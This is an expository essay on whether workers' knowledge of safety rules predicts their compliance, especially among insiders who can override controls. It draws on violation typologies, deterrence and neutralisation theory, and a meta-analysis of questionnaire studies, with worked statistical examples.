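# Does knowing the safety rules predict compliance among staff who can bypass controls?

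## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

In workplaces where one wrong act can kill people or release something dangerous, employers rely on safety rules and on controls that enforce some of them. They train staff in the rules, often test them, and record who passed. Some of the same staff can also bypass the controls, usually because their jobs require it. For example, a maintenance technician has to open machinery that is normally locked shut, and a computer system's administrator has to reach files that other users cannot. The question is whether training and test results give an employer good reason to expect these staff to follow the rules.

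Suppose a technician at a chemical plant gets 19 out of 20 on her annual multiple-choice test of the site's safety rules. She also holds the key to an interlock, a device that stops a mixing vessel whenever someone opens its guard. With the key she can run the vessel with the guard open, which the rules allow for certain repairs if a supervisor has signed a permit. On her next night shift, the guard sensor trips falsely when the batch is already two hours late and the supervisor is at the far end of the plant. The question is how well her manager can predict from her test score whether she will follow the rules on that shift.

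The manager might want to use the scores to predict who will misuse the key, or she might want some assurance that teaching a technician more of the rules would make that technician more likely to follow them. If technicians with higher scores misuse the key less often, the scores could help to decide who should hold it. That would not guarantee that teaching the rules improves compliance. Conscientious people may both study harder and obey more, and then the score would predict obedience even if the course had changed nobody's conduct.

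### Insiders, safeguards and overrides

An insider is a person with authorised access to a facility, system or material, whatever their intentions. Official definitions differ slightly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), limits the term to people with authorised access who could commit or assist a criminal or unauthorised act, which in practice includes nearly everyone with a pass. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who only know about an organisation's resources and people whose access has ended. A 2021 Carnegie Mellon University guide by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues also counts former staff. The narrower sense works better for a question about compliance, because former staff no longer do the work that the rules cover.

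A safeguard is a device, rule or procedure meant to prevent harm or unauthorised action. An unplanned obstacle to work is not a safeguard. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, distinguishes such obstacles, like missing equipment, from barriers deliberately built into a job, like a check of protective equipment before work starts.

An override is any act by which an insider switches off, skips or gets round a safeguard, whether permitted or not. *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), an Energy Institute briefing note, gives an example. A tanker driver expects to load 4,500 litres of product into a compartment, but loading stops at 3,400 litres. He realises that the overfill protection has activated. The compartment may have been partly full when he began, although he checked it, or the probe may be faulty, or the pump may have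 failed. He cannot know which without further checks, but he may override the protection anyway.

The words "whether permitted or not" matter because an override does not always break a rule. When the technician turns her key under a signed permit, she overrides the interlock and complies with the rules. The vessel would behave the same way if she had no permit, but she would be breaking a rule. A count of overrides is therefore a poor measure of rule-breaking unless someone has checked the permits.

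### What counts as knowing the rules

Employers and researchers use "trained" and "knowledgeable" to mean at least four different things. The first is attendance, meaning that someone completed a course. The second is rule knowledge, the ability to state or recognise what a rule requires, and passing a written test is evidence of it. The third is procedural skill, the ability to carry out the required steps correctly. The fourth is a person's belief, well founded or not, about how well they know the rules.

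Recognising, performing and describing a procedure are separate abilities. The technician may pick the correct isolation sequence from four printed options and still get it wrong at the panel, while an experienced colleague may perform it perfectly but struggle to describe it. The psychologist James Reason, whose classification of rule-breaking much safety guidance follows, notes in his chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008) that people often cannot recall the details of habitual skilled actions, which is why nobody writes a procedure for using a screwdriver.

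Belief is the easiest of the four to mistake for knowledge. Reason lists explanations that petrochemical workers gave for not following formal procedures, including that they were unaware a procedure existed and that they assumed they already knew what was in it. Workers in either group could tick "strongly agree" beside "I know the safety rules for my job". A survey built on such items therefore measures confidence, though the result may be labelled "safety knowledge".

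### Errors and violations

An error is an unintended departure from a rule, and a violation is a deliberate one, with or without intent to harm. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes nearly the same distinction in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), but it counts an unintended act as an error only if it leads to an undesirable outcome. It is better to drop that condition, because a technician who forgets to re-engage an interlock has made an error even if nobody opens the guard that night.

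Errors include slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does something else, such as turning the key on the neighbouring vessel. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting an interlock. In a mistake, a person carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. HSE says even the most experienced, well-trained and motivated staff make slips and lapses, so a perfect test score does not protect against them.

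*Bending The Rules*, an undated paper by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues on managing violations at work, includes an "unintentional violation" category for employees who do not know or understand the rule. The Energy Institute has a similar category, even though the same note defines a violation as the deliberate act of someone who knows it is against the rules. Under the definitions above, these departures are errors. Teaching people a rule removes departures caused by ignorance almost by definition, so a study that counts them as violations may well find that knowledge reduces violations without showing anything about people who know the rule and break it.

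Reason classifies deliberate rule violations mainly by why people commit them. A routine violation is a habitual shortcut, such as walking across the grass in a park because the path takes longer. Routine violations are more common where managers rarely punish violations or reward compliance. An optimising violation serves a personal goal unrelated to the task, usually excitement or relief from boredom. Reason's example is a mariner who steers close to another ship to show off his handling.

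A situational violation occurs because a rule does not fit the job. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters (the workers who couple wagons) from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some shackles were too short to connect unless the buffers were momentarily compressed, so the only immediate way to couple the wagons was to stand between them as the engine pushed. Reason adds that workers who first break a rule out of necessity often find the forbidden way easier, and it becomes a habit.

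He also describes exceptional violations, which occur in novel or rare circumstances. For example, two people are inspecting a pipeline when hydrogen sulphide overcomes one of them in the pit. His partner jumps in after him, despite being trained to radio for help and stay out.

An investigator who knows only that the technician turned the key cannot tell which of these kinds of violation it was. It is routine if the whole night crew runs the vessel with the guard open, and situational if she cannot finish the batch any other way. Sources also define the kinds differently, so comparing studies requires checking their definitions first. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, "optimising" means trying to improve the work situation, not seeking thrills. The Energy Institute separates rule-breaking for the employer's benefit from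 rule-breaking for one's own. Reason's research on violations began with road accidents and with injuries in oil and gas exploration. His scheme describes ordinary drivers and crews, so it may need adjusting for people whose job includes the power to override controls.

### Shortcuts and sabotage

In all of these kinds, the person means no harm. Reason calls breaking a rule in order to cause harm "malicious circumvention". He contrasts it with "mistaken circumvention", where someone wrongly judges that a good rule can be set aside. His main example of the second is the Chernobyl reactor crew of 1986, who shut down one safety system after another to complete a test, apparently without understanding the reactor's basic physics.

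Security guidance draws the same distinction in different terms. The IAEA distinguishes an insider adversary, who acts knowingly and intentionally, from an unwitting insider, whom an adversary exploits without the insider noticing. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a short research overview, divides insiders who mean no harm into those who make honest mistakes and those who are negligent, because better training may prevent mistakes, whereas negligence calls for better engagement with the work. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the American agency's latest guide also covers malicious, negligent and unintentional acts.

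The two traditions study different people. Hudson and colleagues place sabotage outside their scope, and NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from the Australian offshore regulator, treats it as a matter for discipline, separate from human error. Safety studies of compliance therefore describe mostly well-meaning staff, and their results are weak evidence about thieves or saboteurs. For these people, knowing more may even reduce compliance. The IAEA lists knowledge, alongside access and authority, among the advantages insiders have over outside attackers, because someone who understands a protection system may know how to defeat it.

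### Four ways of measuring compliance

Compliance means doing what the rule requires when it applies, whether or not the rule is a good one. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure sent staff to muster in the accommodation area, and most of those who complied died there; some divers who disobeyed and climbed down survived, as Reason recounts. Such cases suggest that not every departure from a rule is a failure. Compliance is difficult to measure, and each of the usual methods has its own bias.

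Self-report is the cheapest way to measure compliance. Researchers ask people how often they follow the rules. Respondents forget, and they may change their answers to look good or avoid trouble. Honest answers may also be wrong because, as Hudson and colleagues point out, a routine violation can become so ordinary that people no longer feel they are breaking a rule. They are then unlikely to mention it on a questionnaire.

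A supervisor's rating avoids the worker's bias in their own favour but introduces the supervisor's biases. Supervisors see only part of each shift, tend to rate likeable or productive staff well on everything, and may quietly welcome a shortcut that gets the batch out on time. If they have seen the test results, these may also influence their ratings, making the ratings match the scores more closely than actual compliance does.

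Direct observation needs trained observers and a list of safe and unsafe behaviours, much like the workplace programmes described in HSE's *Behavioural safety*. It comes closest to measuring compliance itself. But people tend to behave better when they know someone is watching, and an observer who visits for an hour will probably miss an override that happens twice a year.

System logs record events automatically, at all hours, and do not depend on anyone's memory. For the tanker driver, a log could show an override at 3,400 litres, but not whether he had misdiagnosed the fault or just wanted to get home. Logs also miss whatever happens outside the system, such as a guard held open with a piece of wire. Insiders can sometimes alter logs, and this bias is worst for the people with the most privileges. The IAEA gives falsified records as one way an insider could hide repeated small thefts of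 nuclear material.

### How to read r and d

Studies that compare two measures across a group of people usually report a correlation, r, which ranges from -1 to 1 and shows how closely the measures move together. If each person is plotted as a point, an r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, -1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means the measures have no straight-line relation.

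Suppose five technicians score 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 on the test, and an observer sees them follow 7, 5, 8, 6 and 9 of ten required steps, in the same order. The averages are 18 and 7. Multiply each technician's distance from the average score by her distance from the average number of steps, and the products add up to 5. The squared distances add up to 10 for each measure. Then r = 5 / √(10 × 10) = 0.5. Squaring r gives 0.25, meaning that the scores account for a quarter of the variation in steps followed. Even so, the technician who scored 19 followed fewer steps than the one who scored 16. (Five people are far too few for a real study.)

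Studies that compare two groups often report a standardised effect, d, which is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If technicians who took an extra course follow 8 of 10 steps on average, those who did not follow 7, and the standard deviation in each group is 2, then d = (8 − 7) / 2 = 0.5. If both groups follow a bell curve, the average technician who took the course would follow more steps than about 69 per cent of those who did not. Whether the difference can be attributed to the course depends on how technicians ended up in each group. If keen technicians volunteered, they may already have been following more steps before the course began.

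### Why people with override powers are a special case

Most research on safety knowledge and compliance covers ordinary staff, but employers select the staff who can bypass controls, perhaps after years of satisfactory work, so this group may already exclude careless people. Nearly everyone in it also passes the test of the safety rules, so their scores vary little, which weakens any correlation between scores and compliance (statisticians call this range restriction).

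The interlock also does not physically stop the technician, because she has a key and can choose whether to keep the guard shut. An operator without a key may leave it shut because the vessel will not run with it open, and an observer would then record compliance that has little to do with what the operator knows or intends. The technician may also work alone, and Reason argues that when front-line operators are isolated, responsibility for guiding their behaviour shifts from the work group to the individual.

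Careful selection could make key-holders more reliable than the average worker, or long experience of harmless overrides could make them less reliable. Even if several hundred operators without a key showed a strong correlation between knowing the rules and following them, that would not show which is true.

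## Why knowing a rule might or might not lead people to follow it

### Knowledge, skill and choice

One influential theory of job performance treats following a safety rule as part of the job, explained by the same few factors as the rest of a person's work. In *A Confirmatory Test of a Model of Performance Determinants*, McCloy, Campbell and Cudeck (1994) proposed that differences in performance have exactly three determinants: declarative knowledge (knowing facts and rules), procedural knowledge and skill, and volitional choice, or motivation. Personality, pay and supervision also matter, but Campbell and Wiernik (2015) argue in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* that they act only through those three. On this view, a technician who knows the rule about her interlock may still choose to bypass it with her key when a batch is late.

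McCloy and colleagues tested the model on data from a large US Army project and found that it fitted well. The project covered enlisted soldiers, few of whom would have been able to override controls.

Neal and Griffin (2002), in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, apply the model to safety. In their account, people fail to comply because they lack the knowledge and skill to do so, or because they aren't motivated enough and choose not to. Safety climate, meaning how workers perceive their employer's safety policies and practices, affects behaviour through knowledge and motivation. Christian, Bradley and colleagues later pooled many studies and found support for a similar chain. Neal and Griffin conclude that managers should find out why people are not complying before choosing a remedy. Training suits a lack of knowledge or skill, but a lack of motivation may come from leadership or the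 design of the work. *Il modello sulla sicurezza di Griffin e Neal*, an Italian test of the model, also recommends working on both knowledge and motivation.

Staff can know a rule and still break it. They can also comply without knowing it, as when a new technician keeps the guard shut only because her colleagues do. But she needs to know the rule to follow it on purpose, including on a night when nobody is there to copy.

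Campbell's theory also implies that knowledge and motivation multiply, so knowledge does not improve the performance of someone with no motivation. The evidence for this is weak. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, reanalysed 40 to 55 datasets on ability, motivation and performance. The separate effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91 per cent of the explained variation in job performance, and their interaction for only about 9 per cent. However, the data covered general mental ability, not knowledge of rules. Ability may partly make up for low motivation when the task is to process more invoices, but it is harder to see how knowing a rule well could make up for not wanting to follow it.

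They also found that ability mattered more than motivation for performance in training, while the two mattered about equally on the job. A written safety test may therefore measure what makes people do well in courses but miss much of what makes them comply at work.

Campbell and Wiernik treat counterproductive behaviour, such as theft, as a separate dimension of performance with its own causes. Knowledge could therefore predict how well technicians run the vessel and still be a poor predictor of which of them will abuse the key.

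The main weakness of the three-part model is that it can explain almost any result. If the technician knows the rule and can follow it but breaks it anyway, the model's defenders can say that she lacked motivation. To test that, a researcher has to measure her motivation separately, preferably before she breaks the rule.

### Deterrence

According to deterrence theory, people break a rule when the benefit of doing so exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose the technician would pay £40 to avoid a two-hour wait for the supervisor, and a suspension would cost her £600. If she thinks the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is £30, so she takes the shortcut. If she thinks it is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is £60, so she waits.

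To be deterred from breaking a rule, an employee needs to know that it exists and that breaking it carries a penalty. More teaching may raise her test score, but it does not affect her decision unless it changes her estimate of the penalty or her odds of being caught. Staff who can override controls may also be less likely to be caught than their colleagues, because they often work alone and some can alter the records.

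In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) describes how widely people apply this reasoning to organisations. They assume that managers are "amoral calculators" who accept wrongdoing when they expect to gain more from it than they lose. Vaughan objects that rational choice theory concentrates on consequences and ignores how people form their preferences. Her objection came from a case she had expected to fit the theory.

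### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan studied the records and found that the supposed rule violations were consistent with NASA's own rules, as she explained in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Over several years, engineers and managers had together come to see repeated signs of trouble as acceptable, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She had been looking for an example of an organisation that had violated rules, and she told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report made Challenger look like a typical one, with production pressure and managers who ignored known flaws.

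Testing staff on NASA's rules would probably not have revealed the problem, because they were following those rules. This also makes Challenger poor evidence about why people break rules they know. Other writers use Vaughan's term more broadly. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on health care, describes how staff skip safety procedures, see no harm result and carry on until skipping them is normal practice. This is close to what Reason calls a routine violation, where someone can know a rule fully and never follow it. A nurse might state the rule correctly in a test every year while new colleagues learn from her to skip it.

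The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen puts more weight on workload and cost. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he starts from the fact that instructions cannot cover every circumstance. They are usually written for one task at a time, while workers handle several at once. Workers therefore adapt their instructions all the time, even in nuclear plants, and he notes that civil servants can strike simply by following their rules exactly.

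As workers adapt, they find out which methods take less effort, while managers press for methods that cost less. Both pressures push work towards the boundary of safe operation. Where a plant has several layers of protection, defeating one usually has no visible effect, so the worker sees no reason to stop. How close she is to an accident also depends on which other layers her colleagues have weakened. If the technician runs the vessel with the guard open, she may be relying on an emergency stop that a maintenance crew disconnected last week.

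Rasmussen's examples include the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. People in several parts of a shipping company, each trying to save time or money, had created the conditions for the capsize, and none of them could see the whole situation. Such evidence is limited because it starts from accidents, and organisations that came under the same pressure but did not drift rarely appear in court reports. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real plants behave this way.

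Rasmussen accepts that teaching workers through safety campaigns can counter the pressure for efficiency, but only for as long as the campaigns continue. He expects more from making the boundary of safe work visible and letting workers practise near it. Knowing where that boundary lies is different from knowing the rule. The technician may know that the guard must stay shut but not how close an arm can get to the blades before they catch a sleeve.

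### Excuses prepared in advance

Neutralisation theory, from criminology, describes how people who accept a rule in general excuse themselves from it on a particular occasion. They find the excuse before they act, and it removes the guilt or fear that would otherwise stop them. A technician might tell herself that nobody will get hurt (denial of injury), that management left her no alternative by understaffing the shift (denial of responsibility), or that the batch has to be finished (defence of necessity). She might also feel that years of careful work have earned her one lapse (the metaphor of the ledger).

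People need an excuse for breaking a rule only if they know about it, so neutralisation concerns the people who would pass a test on the rules. Thorough knowledge may even give people better excuses, since someone who knows the permitted exceptions can persuade herself that her situation is nearly one of them.

*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applied neutralization theory to employees who break information security policies, and tested it alongside the effect of sanctions. Participants read short scenarios in which an employee breaks a policy, then said how likely they would be to do the same. *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2019) added moral beliefs and compared cultures.

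The penalties in such research are mostly moderate, but *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* extends the method to future auditors, who understand that falsifying information could end their careers. Like staff who can bypass controls, they know the rules and have a lot to lose, but they had not yet started the job. All these scenario studies measure intentions, and people may not know what they would do at three in the morning with a batch running late. Agreeing with an excuse on a questionnaire may also result from past violations rather than cause future ones.

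### How knowledge might make things worse

The IAEA counts knowledge among an insider's advantages, and ordinary training can supply it. Learning how an interlock detects an open guard teaches an employee something about how to fool it, and an employee who knows that supervisors review the override log on Fridays can work out which days are safest for bypassing the interlock. *Neutralization Tendencies in Information Systems Security Violation* attributes much of the threat from employees to the knowledge and privileges that organisations entrust to them. People often cite the trader Jérôme Kerviel as an example because he had worked in the part of his bank that processed and checked trades.

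This is an argument, and one trader's case can't show how large the effect is. It also concerns knowing how a control works more than knowing the rule. Knowing that the guard must stay shut is almost no help to a saboteur. But courses for technicians and administrators usually have to teach both, because nobody can maintain an interlock without understanding how it works.

Knowing more about the safety rules is probably harmless for a well-meaning technician, and it may help her see why a control matters. But insiders who intend to bypass the control could mislead researchers. If those who know the rules best are also best at hiding their overrides, they will look the most compliant in the log.

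### How much can teaching a common rule achieve?

Some simple arithmetic shows why the value of teaching depends on how many people already know the rule. Let k be the share of staff who know it, c1 the rate of compliance among those who do, and c0 the rate among those who do not. Then

Compliance = k × c1 + (1 − k) × c0

Suppose 95 per cent of technicians know the guard rule. Those who know it comply 80 per cent of the time, and the rest comply 40 per cent of the time, through habit or imitation. Overall compliance is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 78 per cent. If the employer teaches the rule to the remaining 5 per cent, compliance rises to 80 per cent, and teaching the rule cannot raise it further. If the employer instead persuades those who already know the rule to comply 90 per cent of the time, perhaps by having a supervisor within reach at night, compliance rises to 87.5 per cent.

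These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. Let k be the share of staff who know the rule, c1 the compliance rate among them, and c0 the rate among everyone else. Teaching everyone the rule raises overall compliance by (1 − k) × (c1 − c0), which approaches zero as k approaches 1. Raising c1 by some amount raises overall compliance by k times that amount, so the effect is greatest when everyone knows the rule.

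The result reverses when few people know the rule. With the same compliance rates, teaching everyone raises compliance more than raising c1 to 0.90 does whenever k is below 0.80. Suppose the plant introduces a new rule and only 30 per cent of technicians have heard of it, so compliance is 52 per cent. Teaching the others raises it to 80 per cent, while increasing motivation among those who know the rule raises it only to 55 per cent.

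The case for teaching is also stronger when rules are complicated. People may keep a guard shut by habit, but hardly anyone who doesn't know a twelve-step isolation will carry it out correctly by luck, so c0 is close to zero. The share of staff who really know the procedure may also be well below the share who passed the test.

Accident investigators looking at the same figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that knowing the rule makes little difference. In the original example, technicians fail to comply 22 per cent of the time. Those who know the rule account for 19 of those 22 percentage points, or about 86 per cent of violations. Knowing the rule doubles compliance in this example, but people who know it still commit most of the violations because they make up most of the staff.

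The model's prediction of 80 per cent compliance depends on newly taught technicians complying as often as those who already knew the rule. That is doubtful if those who hadn't learned it are also less conscientious. If they complied only half the time after the course, overall compliance would be 78.5 per cent. But a good course might also raise c1 by explaining why the rule exists or reminding people that someone checks.

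### What the data could show

These theories overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Campbell, for example, could accept deterrence and neutralisation as accounts of motivation. But the theories lead to different predictions about what changes compliance among people who already know the rule.

| Account | What the data should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
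| Knowledge, skill and motivation | Teaching helps people who lack knowledge or skill, and does little for those who lack only motivation | People who know the rule, can follow it and were willing beforehand still often break it |
| Deterrence | Compliance rises when staff learn that detection is likelier or penalties are heavier, with test scores unchanged | Staff notice the change and behave as before |
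| Drift | Compliance falls as workload and cost pressure grow, and slips back after safety campaigns end | Compliance holds for years under heavy pressure with nothing pushing the other way |
| Normalisation of deviance | Newcomers who know the rule come to follow it about as often as their crew does | Newcomers keep to the rule in crews that skip it |
| Neutralisation | Among people with equal knowledge, those who accept excuses later break more rules | Accepting excuses predicts stated intentions but not observed conduct |
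| Knowledge of weak points | Independent checks find more concealed overrides among those who know the control best | Such checks find no more among experts than among others with the same access |

A weak correlation between test scores and compliance would do little to show which of these accounts is right, because it is consistent with all of them. In the worked example, the correlation between knowing the rule and complying on a given occasion is about 0.21 when 95 per cent of staff know the rule. If only half knew it, the correlation would be about 0.41, even though knowing the rule would make the same difference to each person. A better test would track compliance among the same key-holders as their workload or the chance of detection changed and their scores stayed the same. To test the last account, researchers would also need a record of overrides that the key-holders could not alter.

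## Surveys that compare safety knowledge with reported compliance

Following the same key-holders for years is slow and expensive, so most researchers have instead used questionnaires that ask workers how well they know the safety rules and how often they follow them. The answers are quite strongly correlated. But in nearly all of these studies the same person supplied both answers, and almost none of the respondents are known to have had the power to override controls.

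### The pooled result

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combines 90 studies of behaviour and accidents at work, excluding driving. Eight of its samples, totalling 2,803 people, had measures of both safety knowledge and compliance, which the paper defines as the safety behaviour that an organisation requires. The average correlation between the two was 0.46, or 0.60 after correction for unreliable measures (95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71).

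The correction deals with random error. A worker misreads a question, or hesitates between "agree" and "strongly agree", and such accidents blur any real relation between two measures. Researchers estimate the amount of blur from each questionnaire's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that here reflects how well its items agree with one another. The formula is

Corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

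Average reliability was about 0.78 for knowledge and 0.73 for compliance, so the formula gives 0.46 / √(0.78 × 0.73), or about 0.61. (The published figure differs slightly because Christian and colleagues corrected each study separately.)

The 0.60 is an estimate of what the correlation between knowledge and compliance would be if researchers could measure both without random error. A manager has to use real test scores, which contain error, so for her purposes only the compliance measure needs correcting. That gives 0.46 / √0.73, or about 0.54. Test scores would still be a useful predictor at that level if the underlying data were sound.

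Three-quarters of those data come from the researchers whose model Christian and colleagues were testing. A study that Griffin and Neal published in 2000 supplied two samples of Australian manufacturing and mining employees, which contain 1,590 of the 2,803 people. An Australian hospital sample, from a study by Neal, Griffin and a colleague, adds 525. The eight results are therefore less independent than they look, though this is no reason to distrust the samples. The other samples covered Swedish fishermen, food-processing and manufacturing workers, hazardous-waste workers, and staff in petroleum and telecommunications. The 90 studies included one of a nuclear power plant, but it did not measure safety knowledge.

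Some of these people, such as plant technicians, probably could bypass a safeguard. Christian and colleagues did not report results for them separately.

One of their predictions was that knowledge would correlate more strongly with compliance than with participation, meaning voluntary acts such as helping a colleague work safely. The corrected correlations were almost identical, at 0.60 and 0.61. If knowing the rules mainly helped people to follow them, one would expect a stronger correlation with required behaviour than with voluntary behaviour. The similar figures fit better with a more general explanation, perhaps that some workers care about every aspect of safety, or that some rate themselves highly on everything.

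### Accidents

Safety knowledge had almost no relation to accidents and injuries. The corrected correlation was -0.11 across three samples and 461 people, with a confidence interval from -0.33 to 0.12, so the true value could be zero. Christian and colleagues also examined 22 less direct influences, such as personality and safety climate, and 20 of them were more strongly related to accidents than knowledge was.

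This result is close to what one should expect even if the 0.60 is right, so it is weaker evidence against safety training than it appears. Accidents are rare and depend partly on luck, and compliance had a corrected correlation of only -0.14 with them. If knowledge prevents accidents only by making people comply, its correlation with accidents should be about 0.60 × -0.14, or -0.08. A sample of 461 people is too small to reliably distinguish -0.08 from zero, so accident figures cannot settle whether the link between knowledge and compliance is real.

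### The part that motivation plays

Christian and colleagues also fitted a path model, a set of equations in which each factor can influence the ones after it. In their model, a good safety climate and a conscientious personality increase motivation, and climate and motivation both increase knowledge. Knowledge and motivation improve safety performance, which includes voluntary as well as required behaviour, and better performance reduces accidents.

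With motivation held constant, a worker one standard deviation higher on knowledge was 0.41 standard deviations higher on performance. Motivation had a smaller direct effect, 0.30, but motivated people also learn more, which added 0.23. On these figures, motivation's total effect was 0.52 after rounding, larger than the effect of knowledge.

The same numbers show how much of the simple correlation comes from motivation. Knowledge and performance had a corrected correlation of 0.61, and knowledge and motivation one of 0.66. The correlation of 0.61 splits into two parts:

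0.61 ≈ 0.41 + (0.66 × 0.30)

The second part, about 0.20, exists because motivated workers both know more and behave more safely. So roughly a third of the correlation would disappear if an employer taught people the rules without making them care more about safety. A high score still helps a manager predict behaviour, even when it is mostly a sign of motivation. For a manager deciding whether to pay for another course, 0.41 is the better guide, though it assumes the model has the causal directions right.

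The first version of the model had no path from motivation to knowledge and fitted poorly, scoring 0.68 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Christian and colleagues then looked at which changes would improve the fit, added that path, and got 0.90. The path is plausible, and they cite research on learning to support it, but they chose it after seeing the data. The figure of 0.66 comes from two samples with 714 people in total. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time, and Christian and colleagues accept that safe behaviour might increase motivation as well as result from it. For example, a technician who has kept the guard shut for ten years may reasonably conclude that she cares about safety.

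A third factor could also raise or lower both measures. Probst's *Safety and Insecurity* surveyed 136 manufacturing employees, one of the eight samples. The results were consistent with the prediction that job insecurity harms both safety knowledge and compliance, but does less harm where the organisation's safety climate is strong. In a plant where only some workers fear for their jobs, knowledge and compliance could therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

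### When people rate themselves twice

In seven of the eight samples, workers reported both their own knowledge and compliance. A typical knowledge scale, adapted from Griffin and Neal's, contains items such as "I know and understand my safety responsibilities", which measure confidence.

Suppose one technician likes to present herself well and ticks "strongly agree" on every question about knowledge and compliance, while a more self-critical colleague ticks "agree". The first will seem more knowledgeable and more compliant, even if both know the same rules and follow them equally often. With enough people like them, these answering habits alone can produce a correlation between reported knowledge and reported compliance.

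The correction for unreliability makes this worse. It treats only inconsistent answers as error, and someone who flatters herself on every item is perfectly consistent. Suppose that half of the variation in each measure comes from real differences between workers, a quarter from a flattering style that affects both measures equally, and a quarter from random error. Suppose also that actual knowledge and actual compliance have a correlation of 0.40, and that neither has anything to do with style. The observed correlation is then

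(0.50 × 0.40) + 0.25 = 0.45

Each measure has a reliability of 0.75, because the flattering style is consistent and so counts towards reliability. The corrected correlation is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. These proportions are invented, but with a true correlation of 0.40 they reproduce the pooled figures almost exactly. If the style accounted for only a tenth of the variation, the true correlation would be about 0.54. Nobody can tell from the questionnaires alone how large that share is.

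Christian and colleagues looked for signs that self-reporting inflates correlations, using safety climate because they had the most data on it. If it does, climate should correlate more strongly with behaviour that workers report themselves than with behaviour taken from records or observers. They found no clear sign of this. For accidents, individual workers' views of the climate correlated more strongly with medical and official records (-0.20) than with self-reports (-0.13). They concluded that the bias may not be a major concern in safety research and that self-reports might even slightly understate some relations.

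The conclusion is reasonable for accidents, where there were several samples of each kind, but much weaker for behaviour. Among studies of individuals, 92 per cent of all outcome measures were self-reports, and the comparison for safety behaviour was between 30 self-report samples and a single sample with independent measurement. That sample gave a very high correlation (0.88), but one sample cannot establish much. Among studies of work groups, three samples with archival or observed behaviour also gave a higher correlation than the self-reports (0.69 against 0.59), while the only sample with supervisors' ratings gave a lower one (0.35).

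The check also could not address a difference between climate and knowledge. Climate questions are about what the employer does, such as whether managers take safety seriously, so a worker who wants to look good gains little by answering favorably. When she rates her own knowledge and compliance, she can make herself look good by overrating both. There could therefore be no inflation for climate and still a good deal for knowledge.

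Christian and colleagues give two further reasons for confidence in self-reports. The first is that measures of safety behaviour are more reliable than ratings by supervisors and colleagues usually are, but workers who consistently overrated themselves would produce that result too. The second, more persuasive reason is that an earlier study found only minimal differences between workers' ratings of their own safety behaviour and those given by colleagues and supervisors.

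### Records and supervisors' ratings

*General Safety Performance*, by Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2002), is that earlier study and the one exception among the eight samples. It measured knowledge from records and compliance from supervisors' reports, so workers' opinions of themselves could not affect either measure, though supervisors' biases could affect the measure of compliance. The 133 participants worked with hazardous waste as operators, technicians, electricians, engineers and plumbers. Of all the groups in the pooled result, they are probably the most similar to staff who might hold an interlock key.

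They also make up less than 5 per cent of the total. If each sample counted in proportion to its size and Burke and colleagues had found no correlation, the other seven samples would need to average only 0.48 to produce the pooled 0.46. A strong correlation in Burke and colleagues' data would also have barely changed the pooled figure. The 0.46 therefore reflects almost entirely people's opinions of themselves.

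### A year between the questions

Another way to reduce the problem is to give the two questionnaires at different times, so that a worker's mood on one day cannot affect both. Kao (2015), in *Linking Safety Knowledge to Safety Performance*, did this at a construction contractor serving the oil, gas and power industry in the southern United States. Workers rated their safety knowledge and, a year later, their safety performance. The final sample had 197 workers and 62 first-line supervisors.

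The correlation was 0.38, somewhat below the pooled 0.46. (Kao's measure of performance included voluntary acts such as encouraging colleagues, but the pooled correlation for such broad measures was almost the same.) A gap of a year removes the effect of passing moods, but not of a lasting habit of overrating oneself, because the workers rated themselves both times. Kao acknowledges this and recommends observing behaviour directly in future research. One of the performance items was the strong claim "I follow all safety procedures regardless of the situation I am in", and workers averaged 4.09 out of 5 on the whole scale.

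The delay also cannot establish that knowledge came first. Kao did not measure performance in the first year, so the careful workers may have been just as careful then and learned the rules for that reason. Kao also suggests that workers who performed badly in the first year may have received more feedback and learned from it.

Smith-Crowe, Burke and Landis examined whether an organisation's climate alters the link between safety knowledge and safety performance in *Organizational climate as a moderator of safety knowledge–safety performance relationships* (2003). Kao later examined whether feedback from supervisors alters that link. Workers rated how often their supervisors told them how well they were doing, and Kao averaged the ratings within each team. In teams with plenty of feedback (one standard deviation above the average), each extra point of self-rated knowledge went with about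 half a point more self-rated performance. In teams with little feedback (one standard deviation below), it went with about a tenth of a point more, which Kao could not distinguish from zero.

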